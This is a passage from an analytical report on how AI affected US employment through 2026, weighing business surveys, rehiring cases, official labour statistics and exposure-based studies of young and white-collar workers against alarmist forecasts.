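*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment at their companies over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. This survey is much larger than the survey of financial executives and covers more countries, but the two are not fully independent because Brent Meyer of the Atlanta Fed worked on both.

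Purchasing managers reported more job losses. De Lima, Johnston and Malin, writing for the financial data company S&P Global, subtracted the percentage of businesses that had reduced their workforce because of AI from the percentage that had increased it. The worldwide result was −5 points for the past 12 months and −2 points for the next 12. This method counts companies, not jobs, so if 10 percent of companies cut staff and 5 percent add some, the result is −5 regardless of how many jobs each company cuts or adds.

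The forecast of −2 combines −13 points for large companies with +2 for medium-sized companies and +3 for small ones. One large company can eliminate more jobs than hundreds of small ones create, so total employment could fall more than the −2 suggests.

| Survey | Effect of AI so far | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Baslandze and colleagues, US | Close to zero in 2025 | Just under 0.4 percent fewer jobs in 2026 |
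| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | None at nine in ten companies over three years | 0.7 percent fewer jobs over three years |
| De Lima and colleagues, worldwide | Companies cutting jobs exceed those adding them by 5 points | Companies cutting jobs exceed those adding them by 2 points |

Executives may also be shrinking their companies for other reasons. De Lima and colleagues found that 83 percent of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. They concluded that other causes probably mattered at least as much as AI in many cases.

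Business surveys with less detailed methods give very different answers. Allwork.Space's *1 in 3 Companies Have Already Cut Jobs Thanks to AI* (2026) reported in January that nearly a third of US companies surveyed by *Chief Executive* had reduced headcount because of AI. In March, Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reported that only 9 percent of the chief executives of large US companies surveyed by the consultancy KPMG planned to reduce headcount because of AI that year, while 55 percent expected AI to increase their hiring. The first survey covered past cuts and the second covered plans, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A company that eliminated a single position could be counted in the first survey's total, and neither survey's percentage can be converted into a number of jobs.

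By October, nearly nine in ten of the 400 American chief executives in another KPMG survey expected to hire more workers, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026). But companies that plan to hire may also plan layoffs. NJBIA's *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs* describes a poll of 1,000 hiring managers in which 92 percent of companies planned to hire in 2026 and 55 percent planned to reduce their headcount, so at least 47 percent planned both.

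### Refilling jobs after AI layoffs

Some employers have refilled jobs they cut because of AI. If this is common, part of the job loss is temporary rather than structural. The most widely quoted figures come from Robert Half, a staffing firm. WPXI (2026), a Pittsburgh television station, reported in June that 32 percent of US hiring managers who had eliminated positions after adopting AI were rehiring for the same or similar roles. In Canada the share was 34 percent, according to HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

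These percentages cover only managers who had eliminated positions. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* loosely restates the American result as 3 in 10 employers having cut jobs and later restored them. If a fifth of managers had made such cuts, for example, 32 percent of them would be only about 6 percent of all managers. A manager who eliminated 50 positions and restored two would also count as having reversed course. Even at face value, about two thirds of the managers who made cuts had not refilled the jobs. Robert Half earns money when employers hire, so it has an interest in the message that employers are restoring jobs.

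Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known case. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna then began recruiting people for customer service.

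This was only a partial reversal. Customer Experience Dive reported that the chatbot was still handling two thirds of inquiries, and that the new scheme was partly meant to replace the thousands of outside workers Klarna was already using. Klarna had decided that customers needed better human service, but apart from the scheme's freelance agents, it still did not replace employees who left.

Ford's 350 engineers are a weaker example of rehiring. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the carmaker had brought in these experienced specialists over three years to train younger staff and correct AI tools that were working badly. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, admitted that the company had wrongly expected AI to produce high-quality designs once it had the technical requirements. But in its statement in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers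 After AI Falls Short*, Ford described the 350 as a mix of internal promotions and new talent. Some had worked for Ford before, but the company did not say that they had lost their jobs because of AI.

Ford has also kept expanding its use of AI. One inspection system now uses more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants. AI needed expert help at Ford, but the case doesn't show that Ford dismissed 350 people and then had to rehire them.

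Nobody knows how often companies reverse AI layoffs. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells employment tests, said that companies do not always publicize their reversals (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). WARN notices record mass layoffs, but employers need not report that they later filled the same jobs. They may also refill a job under a new title or with a contractor, which makes the reversal hard to trace.

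SHL's own survey does not solve this problem. It found that 52 percent of workers in the United States and the United Kingdom had "encountered" such rehiring, but International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) notes that this includes people who had only heard about it. One well-known case, such as Klarna's, could account for many of those answers. In the United States, 19 percent reported firsthand experience, but several of them could be describing the same event at one company.

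### Public worry about jobs

Well before Block's announcement, many people expected AI to destroy jobs. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) cites several international polls. In one that Ipsos published in December 2024, 65 percent of respondents expected AI to cause job losses and 43 percent expected it to create jobs, so some must have expected both.

People's expectations for their own jobs vary with the poll. In one, 36 percent thought AI would replace their job within five years, while 60 percent thought it would change how they worked. In a 2025 survey on AI and human development, 57 percent expected AI to replace their current job. The two polls' figures for replacement could differ by 21 points even if nobody had changed their mind. Distinguishing a sudden surge in fear from a steady rise would require asking similar samples the same question before and after February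 2026. These polls show that worry was already high, but not how Block's layoffs affected it.

Workers seem less pessimistic about their own employers than about the economy. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, employees expected AI to increase employment at their companies by 0.5 percent over three years, while executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. Employees may know less about their companies' plans, or executives may overestimate what AI can replace. Gallup found in 2026 that about three in ten American employees thought their organization was expanding its workforce. The question did not mention AI, but the result suggests that many people who read about mass layoffs were not seeing them at work.

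Far fewer people have lost a job to AI than expect to. In a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults, about 3 percent had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, according to Jeffrey Dixon's Fortune article *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Another 6 percent had moved into jobs that AI created, and 9 percent had received promotions linked to AI. The poll covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

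Three percent of employed Americans is about five million people, roughly 25 times the number of AI layoffs that employers announced in 2025 and the first eleven months of 2026. Many small employers never announce layoffs, and the poll covers a longer period. Some workers may also blame AI for a layoff that had another cause. The 3 percent figure is based on only about 38 respondents, too few to show how much each of these explanations contributes.

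## Official statistics: what happened to US jobs after March 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly figures cover the whole country, including small employers and unannounced cuts that don't appear in lists of layoff announcements. The Bureau does not ask whether AI caused a layoff. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of about 60,000 households on who is working and who is looking for work. The number of payroll jobs comes from its other main survey, in which about 119,000 businesses and government agencies report how many people they paid.

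### Unemployment, payrolls and vacancies

Unemployment fell after Block's announcement. The table uses the Bureau's figures compiled in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), with later revisions. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| Month in 2026 | Unemployment rate | Change in payroll jobs | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
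| January | 4.3% | +160,000 | 62.1% |
| February | 4.4% | −156,000 | 62.0% |
| March | 4.3% | +214,000 | 61.9% |
| April | 4.3% | +148,000 | 61.8% |
| May | 4.3% | +63,000 | 61.8% |
| June | 4.2% | +31,000 | 61.5% |
| July | 4.1% | −10,000 | 61.4% |
| August | 4.1% | +186,000 | 61.6% |
| September | 4.2% | +3,000 | 61.8% |
| October | 4.1% | +144,000 | 61.9% |
| November | 4.0% | −6,000 | 61.8% |

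Employers added 773,000 jobs from March through November, or about 86,000 a month. February's job loss, which seems to support the fear that AI is destroying jobs, did not include Block's layoffs. Dorsey announced them on February 26, and the survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Health care, an industry that few people expected AI to hit first, lost 28,000 jobs in February, according to Trading Economics' *US Economy Adds 64K Jobs in November*.

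November's result is also less dramatic than it sounds. Forecasters had expected about 90,000 new jobs, and Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reported that economists found the figures confusing. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a margin of error of about 122,000 for the monthly change, at 90 percent confidence, so the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000, which includes the forecast.

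Once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its payroll estimates against nearly complete tax records. Its preliminary correction for March 2026 was −79,000 jobs, or about 0.1 percent. That error is too small to have hidden a wave of layoffs in the weeks after Block's, though the check does not cover later months.

Job openings rose over the year. Employers had 7.739 million openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that finance and professional services led the openings, while the layoff rate held steady. New claims for unemployment benefits were very low in late September.

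Hiring has not risen with job openings. Employers hired 5.365 million people in October, 104,000 fewer than in September, and the hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent of employment. Some employers may be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, so finding work is probably harder than the rise in openings suggests.

### Graduates and young workers

Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, unemployment was 2.6 percent in October, slightly below June's 2.7 percent. This group includes nearly 69 million people, so losses confined to a few graduate professions might not noticeably change the rate, but the broad collapse in Citrini's scenario would.

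The monthly release has no separate rate for recent graduates. The closest group it covers is people aged 20 to 24, many of whom never went to college. Their unemployment rate rose from 7.1 percent in June to 8.0 percent in September, then fell to 7.5 percent in October. The rate for people aged 25 to 34 hardly changed, at 4.6 percent in June and 4.5 percent in October.

The rise of 0.4 percentage points among the youngest workers amounts to only about 64,000 people, too few for a survey of this size to measure reliably. The rise would fit a cutback in entry-level hiring, but men's and women's rates moved in opposite directions, and a general freeze on graduate hiring ought to have hurt both. Between June and October the rate for men aged 20 to 24 rose from 6.7 to 8.1 percent, while the rate for women fell from 7.6 to 6.8 percent.

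The unemployment rate in management, professional and related occupations fell from 2.7 percent in February 2026 to 2.1 percent in October. Over the same months, the number of people working in sales and office jobs fell from 30.6 million to 30.1 million, which fits the financial executives' expectation that clerical workers would lose the most. None of these figures is seasonally adjusted, so part of each change may be seasonal. They can't be compared with figures from October 2025 because the government shutdown prevented the Bureau from surveying households that month.

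### Information, finance and professional services

The Bureau does have payroll figures for October 2025, which allows a comparison over a full year. The information industry includes software publishers, data centers, telecommunications, film and broadcasting.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2.853 million | 2.734 million | −119,000 (−4.2%) |
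| Financial activities | 9.184 million | 9.085 million | −99,000 (−1.1%) |
| Professional and business services | 22.335 million | 22.604 million | +269,000 (+1.2%) |
| These three together | 34.372 million | 34.423 million | +51,000 (+0.1%) |
| Health care and social assistance | 23.486 million | 24.005 million | +519,000 (+2.2%) |
| All payroll jobs | 158.408 million | 159.293 million | +885,000 (+0.6%) |

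The Bureau has since lowered its estimate of October's total by 78,000 jobs, which puts the overall gain at about 807,000. Health care and social assistance accounts for well over half of that gain.

The three industries most associated with fears of AI job losses gained a few jobs overall. The gain looks larger because the comparison starts in October 2025, when employment in professional and business services was at a recent low. That industry also includes temporary staffing agencies, which supply workers to warehouses and factories as well as offices. The agencies added 74,000 jobs, and without them the three industries would have lost about 23,000.

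Mustafa Suleyman's deadline of 12 to 18 months applied to lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. Legal services employed 1.9 percent more people in October than a year earlier. Employment grew by 2.5 percent in management and technical consulting, was unchanged in accounting, and fell by 0.6 percent in advertising and public relations. His deadline has not passed, and he was talking about tasks, but there is no sign so far that these workers are losing their jobs in large numbers.

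Technology and insurance look worse. Publishing (which includes software), computing infrastructure and computer systems design together lost 75,000 jobs, or 2 percent. Business support services, which include call centers, lost 3.3 percent. AI tools are strong at programming and routine customer service, so the losses are in industries where AI's effect on jobs should appear first. But the information industry's largest loss was 35,000 jobs in telecommunications, which was shrinking long before generative AI.

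Insurers and related businesses lost 90,000 jobs, or 3 percent, which was most of the fall in finance. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, an unusually heavy month. Even twelve such months would total only 69,000, so many of the lost jobs probably disappeared without an announcement, for example when companies did not replace people who left. Securities and investment firms, where much of the work is also reading and analysis, gained 29,000 jobs.

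### The forecasts against the figures

| Forecast | Expected | Latest official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Citrini, October 2026: job openings | Below 5.5 million | 7.74 million |
| Citrini, October 2026: unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Citrini, most of 2026: real wages | Falling | Down about 0.7 percent over the year to November |
| Citrini, June 2028: unemployment | 10.2 percent | 4.0 percent in November 2026 |
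| InvestorPlace, no date: total unemployment | 8 to 13 percent | 4.0 percent in November 2026 |
| InvestorPlace, no date: unemployment among knowledge workers | 15 to 23 percent | 2.1 percent in October 2026 |

Citrini's two markers for the labor market in October were far off. Employers had 2.2 million more openings than in the essay, and there were more openings than unemployed people. In the essay, openings fall by 15 percent in a year. The actual openings rate rose by about 15 percent, from a low of 4.0 percent of jobs in December 2025 to 4.6 percent in October.

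In the essay, job postings in software, finance and consulting also fall sharply in November and December. Openings in finance and professional services rose in October, but the official figures for the following two months are not out yet.

Wages came closer to what the essay described. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year, while inflation was 3.7 percent. But in the essay, displaced office workers push down everyone's pay, and the industry figures don't show that pattern. Average hourly pay in the year to October rose 4.6 percent in information, 3.2 percent in finance and 3.0 percent in professional and business services. It rose least, 2.0 percent, in private education and health services, which was also hiring the most. These averages can mislead, because average pay rises when a company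 dismisses its lowest-paid staff.

Unemployment is now 4 points below the bottom of InvestorPlace's undated range and 9 points below the top. Reaching 8 percent would take about 6.7 million more unemployed people, slightly more than it would have taken in March, when InvestorPlace started from a rate of 4.2 percent. Citrini's scenario has 19 months left, and unemployment would have to rise by about a third of a point a month to reach 10.2 percent by then. It has risen much faster than that in past crises, so the 2026 figures are stronger evidence against the early stages of Citrini's essay than against its ending.

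### What the unemployment rate misses

Unemployment fell in November because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year, according to Rainey. Rainey also quotes Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, who still called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because he thought most people who wanted a job already had one.

Labor force participation fell from 62.0 percent in February to 61.8 percent in November, equivalent to about 550,000 people. If all of them had kept looking for work and none had found it, the unemployment rate in November would have been about 4.4 percent by a rough calculation, the same as in February. People leaving the labor force could therefore explain the whole improvement since Block's layoffs, but too few left to mask a large deterioration.

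Labor force participation fell more sharply before the layoffs, from 62.5 percent in November 2025. Part of that drop may reflect a change in measurement, since the Bureau updates its population estimates every January. People also leave the labor force to retire or study. The number of people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job was 6.0 million in both June and October, so there is little sign that workers were giving up because they had lost hope of finding work.

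#### Slow hiring

If 10 people leave an office of 100 and the employer replaces only five, the staff shrinks by 5 percent and nobody appears in the layoff figures. The applicants who would have got the other five jobs lose out.

The official figures show slow hiring. Unemployed people had been looking for work for an average of 27.1 weeks in October, up from 25.5 in June, and 2.0 million had been looking for at least 27 weeks. Meanwhile, the number of unemployed people who had permanently lost their jobs stayed at about 1.7 million to 1.8 million, though a wave of layoffs should have raised it. Both patterns would appear in a labor market where most people keep their jobs but job seekers struggle to find work, with or without AI.

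#### Immigration

Lower immigration slows the growth of the workforce, so employers need to add fewer jobs to keep unemployment steady. The Bureau's estimate of the population aged 16 and over grew by about 129,000 a month between June and October. If 61.8 percent of the added people join the labor force and 4 percent of that group are unemployed, about 77,000 new jobs a month are enough. Employers added slightly more than that on average after February, so this modest job growth did not raise unemployment.

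It is harder to establish how much of the slow growth comes from immigration. The October 2025 survey is missing, so the October 2026 figures for foreign-born workers can't be compared with those from a year earlier, and the surveys don't record legal status. In October 2026, unemployment was 3.2 percent among foreign-born workers and 4.1 percent among those born in the United States.

#### Severance

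Severance pay can delay the effect of a layoff on the statistics. The employer survey counts people on paid leave as employed, and someone with several months' pay may wait before looking for work. For example, National Mortgage News' *US payrolls rise 64,000 after October drop, unemployment up* reports that 162,000 federal workers left the payroll count in October 2025, when their deferred resignations took effect.

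For the layoffs of early 2026, this delay is largely over. An employee who left Block at the end of February after five years had 25 weeks of severance, which would have run out in August. Unemployment has fallen slightly since August. The November figures would still not include most of the job cuts that insurers and consumer goods makers announced that month.

#### Worse jobs

The Salesforce product manager in Citrini's essay who ends up driving for Uber would count as employed. If many people had made the same move, self-employment should have risen, because most drivers work for themselves. The number of self-employed people without an incorporated business was 9.43 million in June and 9.41 million in October. The share of workers with more than one job rose only from 5.3 to 5.4 percent.

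Another 4.8 million people worked part time in October but wanted full-time work, 339,000 more than a month earlier. Almost all the increase came from employers cutting hours, while the number who could find only part-time jobs did not change. The Bureau's broadest measure of underemployment, which adds these part-time workers and some people who have stopped looking, was 7.9 percent in both June and October.

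These figures don't track individual workers from one job to the next. If a lawyer takes a lower-paid office job at another company, the monthly totals don't change. Pay growth slowed from 3.9 percent in November 2025 to 3.0 percent a year later. Moves into worse jobs would have that effect, but so would smaller raises for people who stayed in the same job.

### Other forces on employment in 2026

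Federal job cuts affected many of the same kinds of workers as AI might. The federal government employed 71,000 fewer people in October 2026 than a year earlier, on top of those who had already left under the resignation program. Many of those who lost or left their jobs were office workers, and those still looking for work compete with new graduates and people laid off by technology companies.

High interest rates also discourage hiring by making borrowing more expensive. The Federal Reserve's target range was 3.75 to 4.00 percent in early December, and economists expected it to rise. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cited interest rates and inflation as reasons employers might be holding back. The conflict with Iran has added to both problems by raising oil prices, which leaves households with less to spend and gives the Fed a reason to keep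 rates high. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses cut 31,000 jobs in November, and transportation and warehousing cut 13,000. Those losses fit pressure from fuel prices better than they fit AI replacing office workers.

The expected rate rise also counts against Citrini's account of 2026. Central banks raise rates when they think spending is too high for prices to stay stable, whereas the displacement spiral starts with too little spending.

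AI also creates jobs while companies build the equipment it needs. Builders and contractors working on offices, factories, data centers and other nonresidential projects added about 135,000 jobs in the year to October, while those working on homes lost about 40,000. High interest rates can explain the losses in housing. Rainey credited investment in AI with helping manufacturing, which added 13,000 jobs in November. If AI eliminated 50,000 jobs at insurers and software companies and its data centers created 50,000 for electricians, total employment would not change.

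All of these forces affect the same totals, and nobody can observe what 2026 would have looked like without one of them. Losing the 502,000 jobs that financial executives expected AI to eliminate this year would raise the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. The rate fell by 0.4 points between February and November, and the published figures can't show whether it would have fallen by 0.7 without AI. An effect as large as InvestorPlace forecast would be visible in the totals, because some other force would have had to create at least six million jobs to offset it. To detect a smaller effect, economists have to compare workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

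## Comparative studies: whether workers more exposed to AI lost ground

Comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't may reveal losses too small to see in the national totals, because both groups face the same economic conditions.

### How the comparisons work

Researchers first score each occupation for exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or already does. One widely used score, which Eloundou and colleagues first published in 2023, rates individual tasks. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. A job with four equally long tasks rated 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 would score about 0.63.

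Other AI exposure scores rank occupations differently. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven and finds that they differ markedly because researchers make different assumptions. A high score doesn't mean employers will want fewer workers, since AI may make each worker more valuable.

Researchers then compare two groups of workers before and after a chosen date. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), for example, compares workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations with those in the least exposed quarter, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its exposure scores use 2018 employment figures, so any effect of AI on employment cannot change which occupations count as exposed.

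The last step is to subtract the change in the less exposed group from the change in the more exposed group, a calculation called difference-in-differences. Suppose the economy consists only of a software company and a hospital.

| Jobs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, exposed | 80 | 64 | −20% |
| Software company, less exposed | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| Hospital, exposed | 20 | 22 | +10% |
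| Hospital, less exposed | 80 | 88 | +10% |
| All exposed jobs | 100 | 86 | −14% |
| All less exposed jobs | 100 | 104 | +4% |

Exposed jobs fell 14 percent while the others grew 4 percent, so the difference-in-differences is −18 percentage points. Neither employer treated its exposed workers any worse than the rest, even though the result looks like harm from AI. The software company, which employed most of the exposed workers, may have cut a fifth of all its staff because borrowing became expensive.

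Economists can correct for this by comparing workers within each employer. In this example, the difference is zero at both the software company and the hospital. The correction removes any shock that affects all of a company's staff equally, and a similar correction does the same for industries. But it can also remove part of AI's effect. If the software company shrank because its customers had started writing their own programs with AI, the difference within the company would still be zero.

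The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers usually check this against earlier years, but the pandemic makes that difficult because many office workers kept their jobs by working from home while restaurants closed.

### Anthropic's study of unemployment

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a new score called observed exposure. It counts tasks that a language model could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work. Tasks that Claude does outright count fully, and tasks where it only assists count half. By the older measure, AI could speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude's observed coverage was only 33 percent. The score leaves out work people do with ChatGPT or other companies' models.

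Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's monthly household survey to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who had no observed exposure, such as cooks, mechanics and bartenders. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers estimated that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. A quarter of the labor force is about 43 million people, so AI could have put roughly 400,000 of them out of work without the study detecting it. That is not far below the 502,000 jobs that financial executives expected AI to eliminate in 2026. The result is good evidence against mass displacement by early 2026, but little evidence against losses on the scale executives were planning.

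The study did find a possible effect on hiring among people aged 22 to 25. Their rate of starting jobs in the most exposed occupations was on average 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. This result was barely statistically significant, and there was no such drop among workers over 25. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of these job starts on 8 March because the labels of the two groups were swapped.

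#### The "Great Recession for white-collar workers"

To show what their method could detect, Massenkoff and McCrory described hypothetical cases, including one in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubles from 3 to 6 percent. They called this a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" because the national rate had doubled, from 5 to 10 percent, in the recession of 2007 to 2009. They did not estimate how likely such a rise was.

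The headline of Angelo (2026), *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, described such a recession as "absolutely possible". In the article, Angelo called it the scenario that everyone in the knowledge economy should be thinking about. He also reported that unemployment had not risen systematically and that a Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr, had raised a similar possibility in a speech. But a reader who saw only the headline would have mistaken an example of what the study could measure for one of its findings.

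The name also makes the example sound larger than it is. If unemployment rose by 3 points among a quarter of workers and stayed the same for everyone else, the national rate would rise by 0.75 points, from 4.3 percent to about 5 percent. That would be painful but far below Citrini's 10.2 percent.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Their 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extends the study to June 2026. It follows the same companies throughout, with 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month.

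From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of this age group fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 young workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Across all ages, employment grew about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose study is the one most often cited as evidence of harm, therefore found no widespread displacement.

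The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed jobs did not lose or leave them at a higher rate than before. Block, by contrast, laid off existing employees.

People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. By a rough calculation, a gap of 21 jobs per 100 among those exposed workers amounts to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample, built up over three and a half years. The gap is large for people trying to start a career, even though it is small relative to the whole economy.

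#### Whether AI caused the gap

Some details suggest that AI contributed to the decline. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright, with no similar decline where people mainly use it for help. The decline was also steepest in states where people use Claude most.

The next table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when the economists account for other influences on jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds. An estimate at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

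| Other influence taken into account | Gap in employment growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Education explains up to half. If employers have cut back on young graduates for other reasons, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates, which adjust for education, are closer to the truth. But AI is especially good at work that depends on what people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's effect. The data can't show which interpretation is right, because no occupation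 in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates among its workers.

Employment in the two groups also moved differently before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall undid the pandemic boom and returned the groups to their old relative position in late 2022. A delayed return to normal is unlikely to explain the other 17 points, which came later.

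A more serious problem is that ADP's clients may not represent the country. The government's American Community Survey shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in ADP's data. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the government survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations. Some young people may have found exposed jobs in those sectors instead, although changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey could explain part of the difference.

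In 2025 the study also led with estimates that compare workers within the same company, but it no longer does. Those estimates still tend to show a decline, but their precision depends on which companies the economists include. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote that this raised "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI had caused. They present the 19 percent as a description of what happened, and it does not measure the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed.

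### The remote work explanation

On 1 June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published on its blog a different explanation for the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) estimated that remote work explained 64 percent of the rise. The bank notes that the views are the economists' own.

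They used the same government household survey as Anthropic. Average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, while the rate for older graduates dipped from 1.9 to 1.8 percent. They then divided occupations into those that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, and those they can't, such as mechanical engineering. By 2022–24, young graduates' unemployment had risen by almost a percentage point in the first group. In the second group, it rose relative to older workers' in 2020 but soon returned to normal.

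Their explanation is that managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance, so companies with remote teams prefer experienced people. They support it with records from one Fortune 500 company, where employees who sat near their colleagues received more feedback. The company hired fewer beginners while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them after it reopened, except on teams spread across several places. This is good evidence about that company, but others may train people differently.

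Emanuel and colleagues doubted that AI was the main cause because youth unemployment rose before AI was in wide use, and because their results persisted when they compared occupations with similar exposure to AI. One reader suggested that older workers had moved into remote jobs and left fewer for the young. Emanuel and colleagues replied that such moves are rare and that the share of the labor force in remote occupations has hardly changed.

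In reply to the remote work explanation, the Stanford economists report that accounting for working from home reduces their gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, a group that includes bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records, the link with AI remained.

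The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they mostly affect the same jobs. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) notes that exposure to the two is highly correlated. Only two occupations in the Stanford study's least AI-exposed fifth can be done remotely, so few people have jobs exposed to one but not the other.

Both explanations may be right about different periods. AI can't have caused a rise in youth unemployment that began before companies used it, and the 64 percent estimate only covers the period up to 2024. Remote work is a weaker explanation for why the payroll gap widened between July 2025 and June 2026, because most companies had adopted remote work years earlier. The studies also measure different things. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead reduces employment in exposed occupations but does not count as unemployed. Emanuel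 and colleagues expect that AI may matter more in the future.

### Other results from 2026

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the second half of the year, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using Anthropic's measure of how people use Claude. The clearest loss was in pay. From 2023, real wages in occupations that scored at least 0.5 on the measure were about 6.5 percent lower than if they had kept pace with the others. About 5.8 million people work in these higher-scoring occupations.

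Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, concluded that companies were capturing the gains from AI by holding down pay rather than cutting staff. But their employment estimate is too imprecise to show that companies weren't cutting staff. It is a 6 percent relative fall, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of 11 percent. The study could easily have missed a loss as large as the one in the payroll records.

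The wage result is also hard to attribute to AI. It was largest among low-paid and service workers, whose pay may have changed unusually after the pandemic for other reasons. The estimated 24 percent decline for service workers rests on only 239 observations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers, although their figures exclude bonuses and overtime.

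Studies of whole industries have produced mixed results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) summarized two of them in June. Johnston and Makridis, using US data through 2024, linked exposure to AI with higher employment in a sector. Tucker, at the Census Bureau, found that hiring of young people fell in exposed industries soon after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline may have begun earlier. Both results could be true if companies hired experienced workers instead of beginners. In August, the Korean news site Newsway reported a Goldman Sachs finding that employment had grown more slowly since late 2022 in industries more exposed to automation by AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States.

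Another approach compares companies that adopt AI with those that don't. *Execution and Evaluation* describes a study of résumés in which junior employment at companies that had advertised for people to introduce generative AI fell about 9 percent relative to other companies within six quarters of early 2023. This comes closer to measuring AI use than an occupation's exposure score does, but early adopters may have been planning to hire fewer junior workers anyway.

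### Call centers

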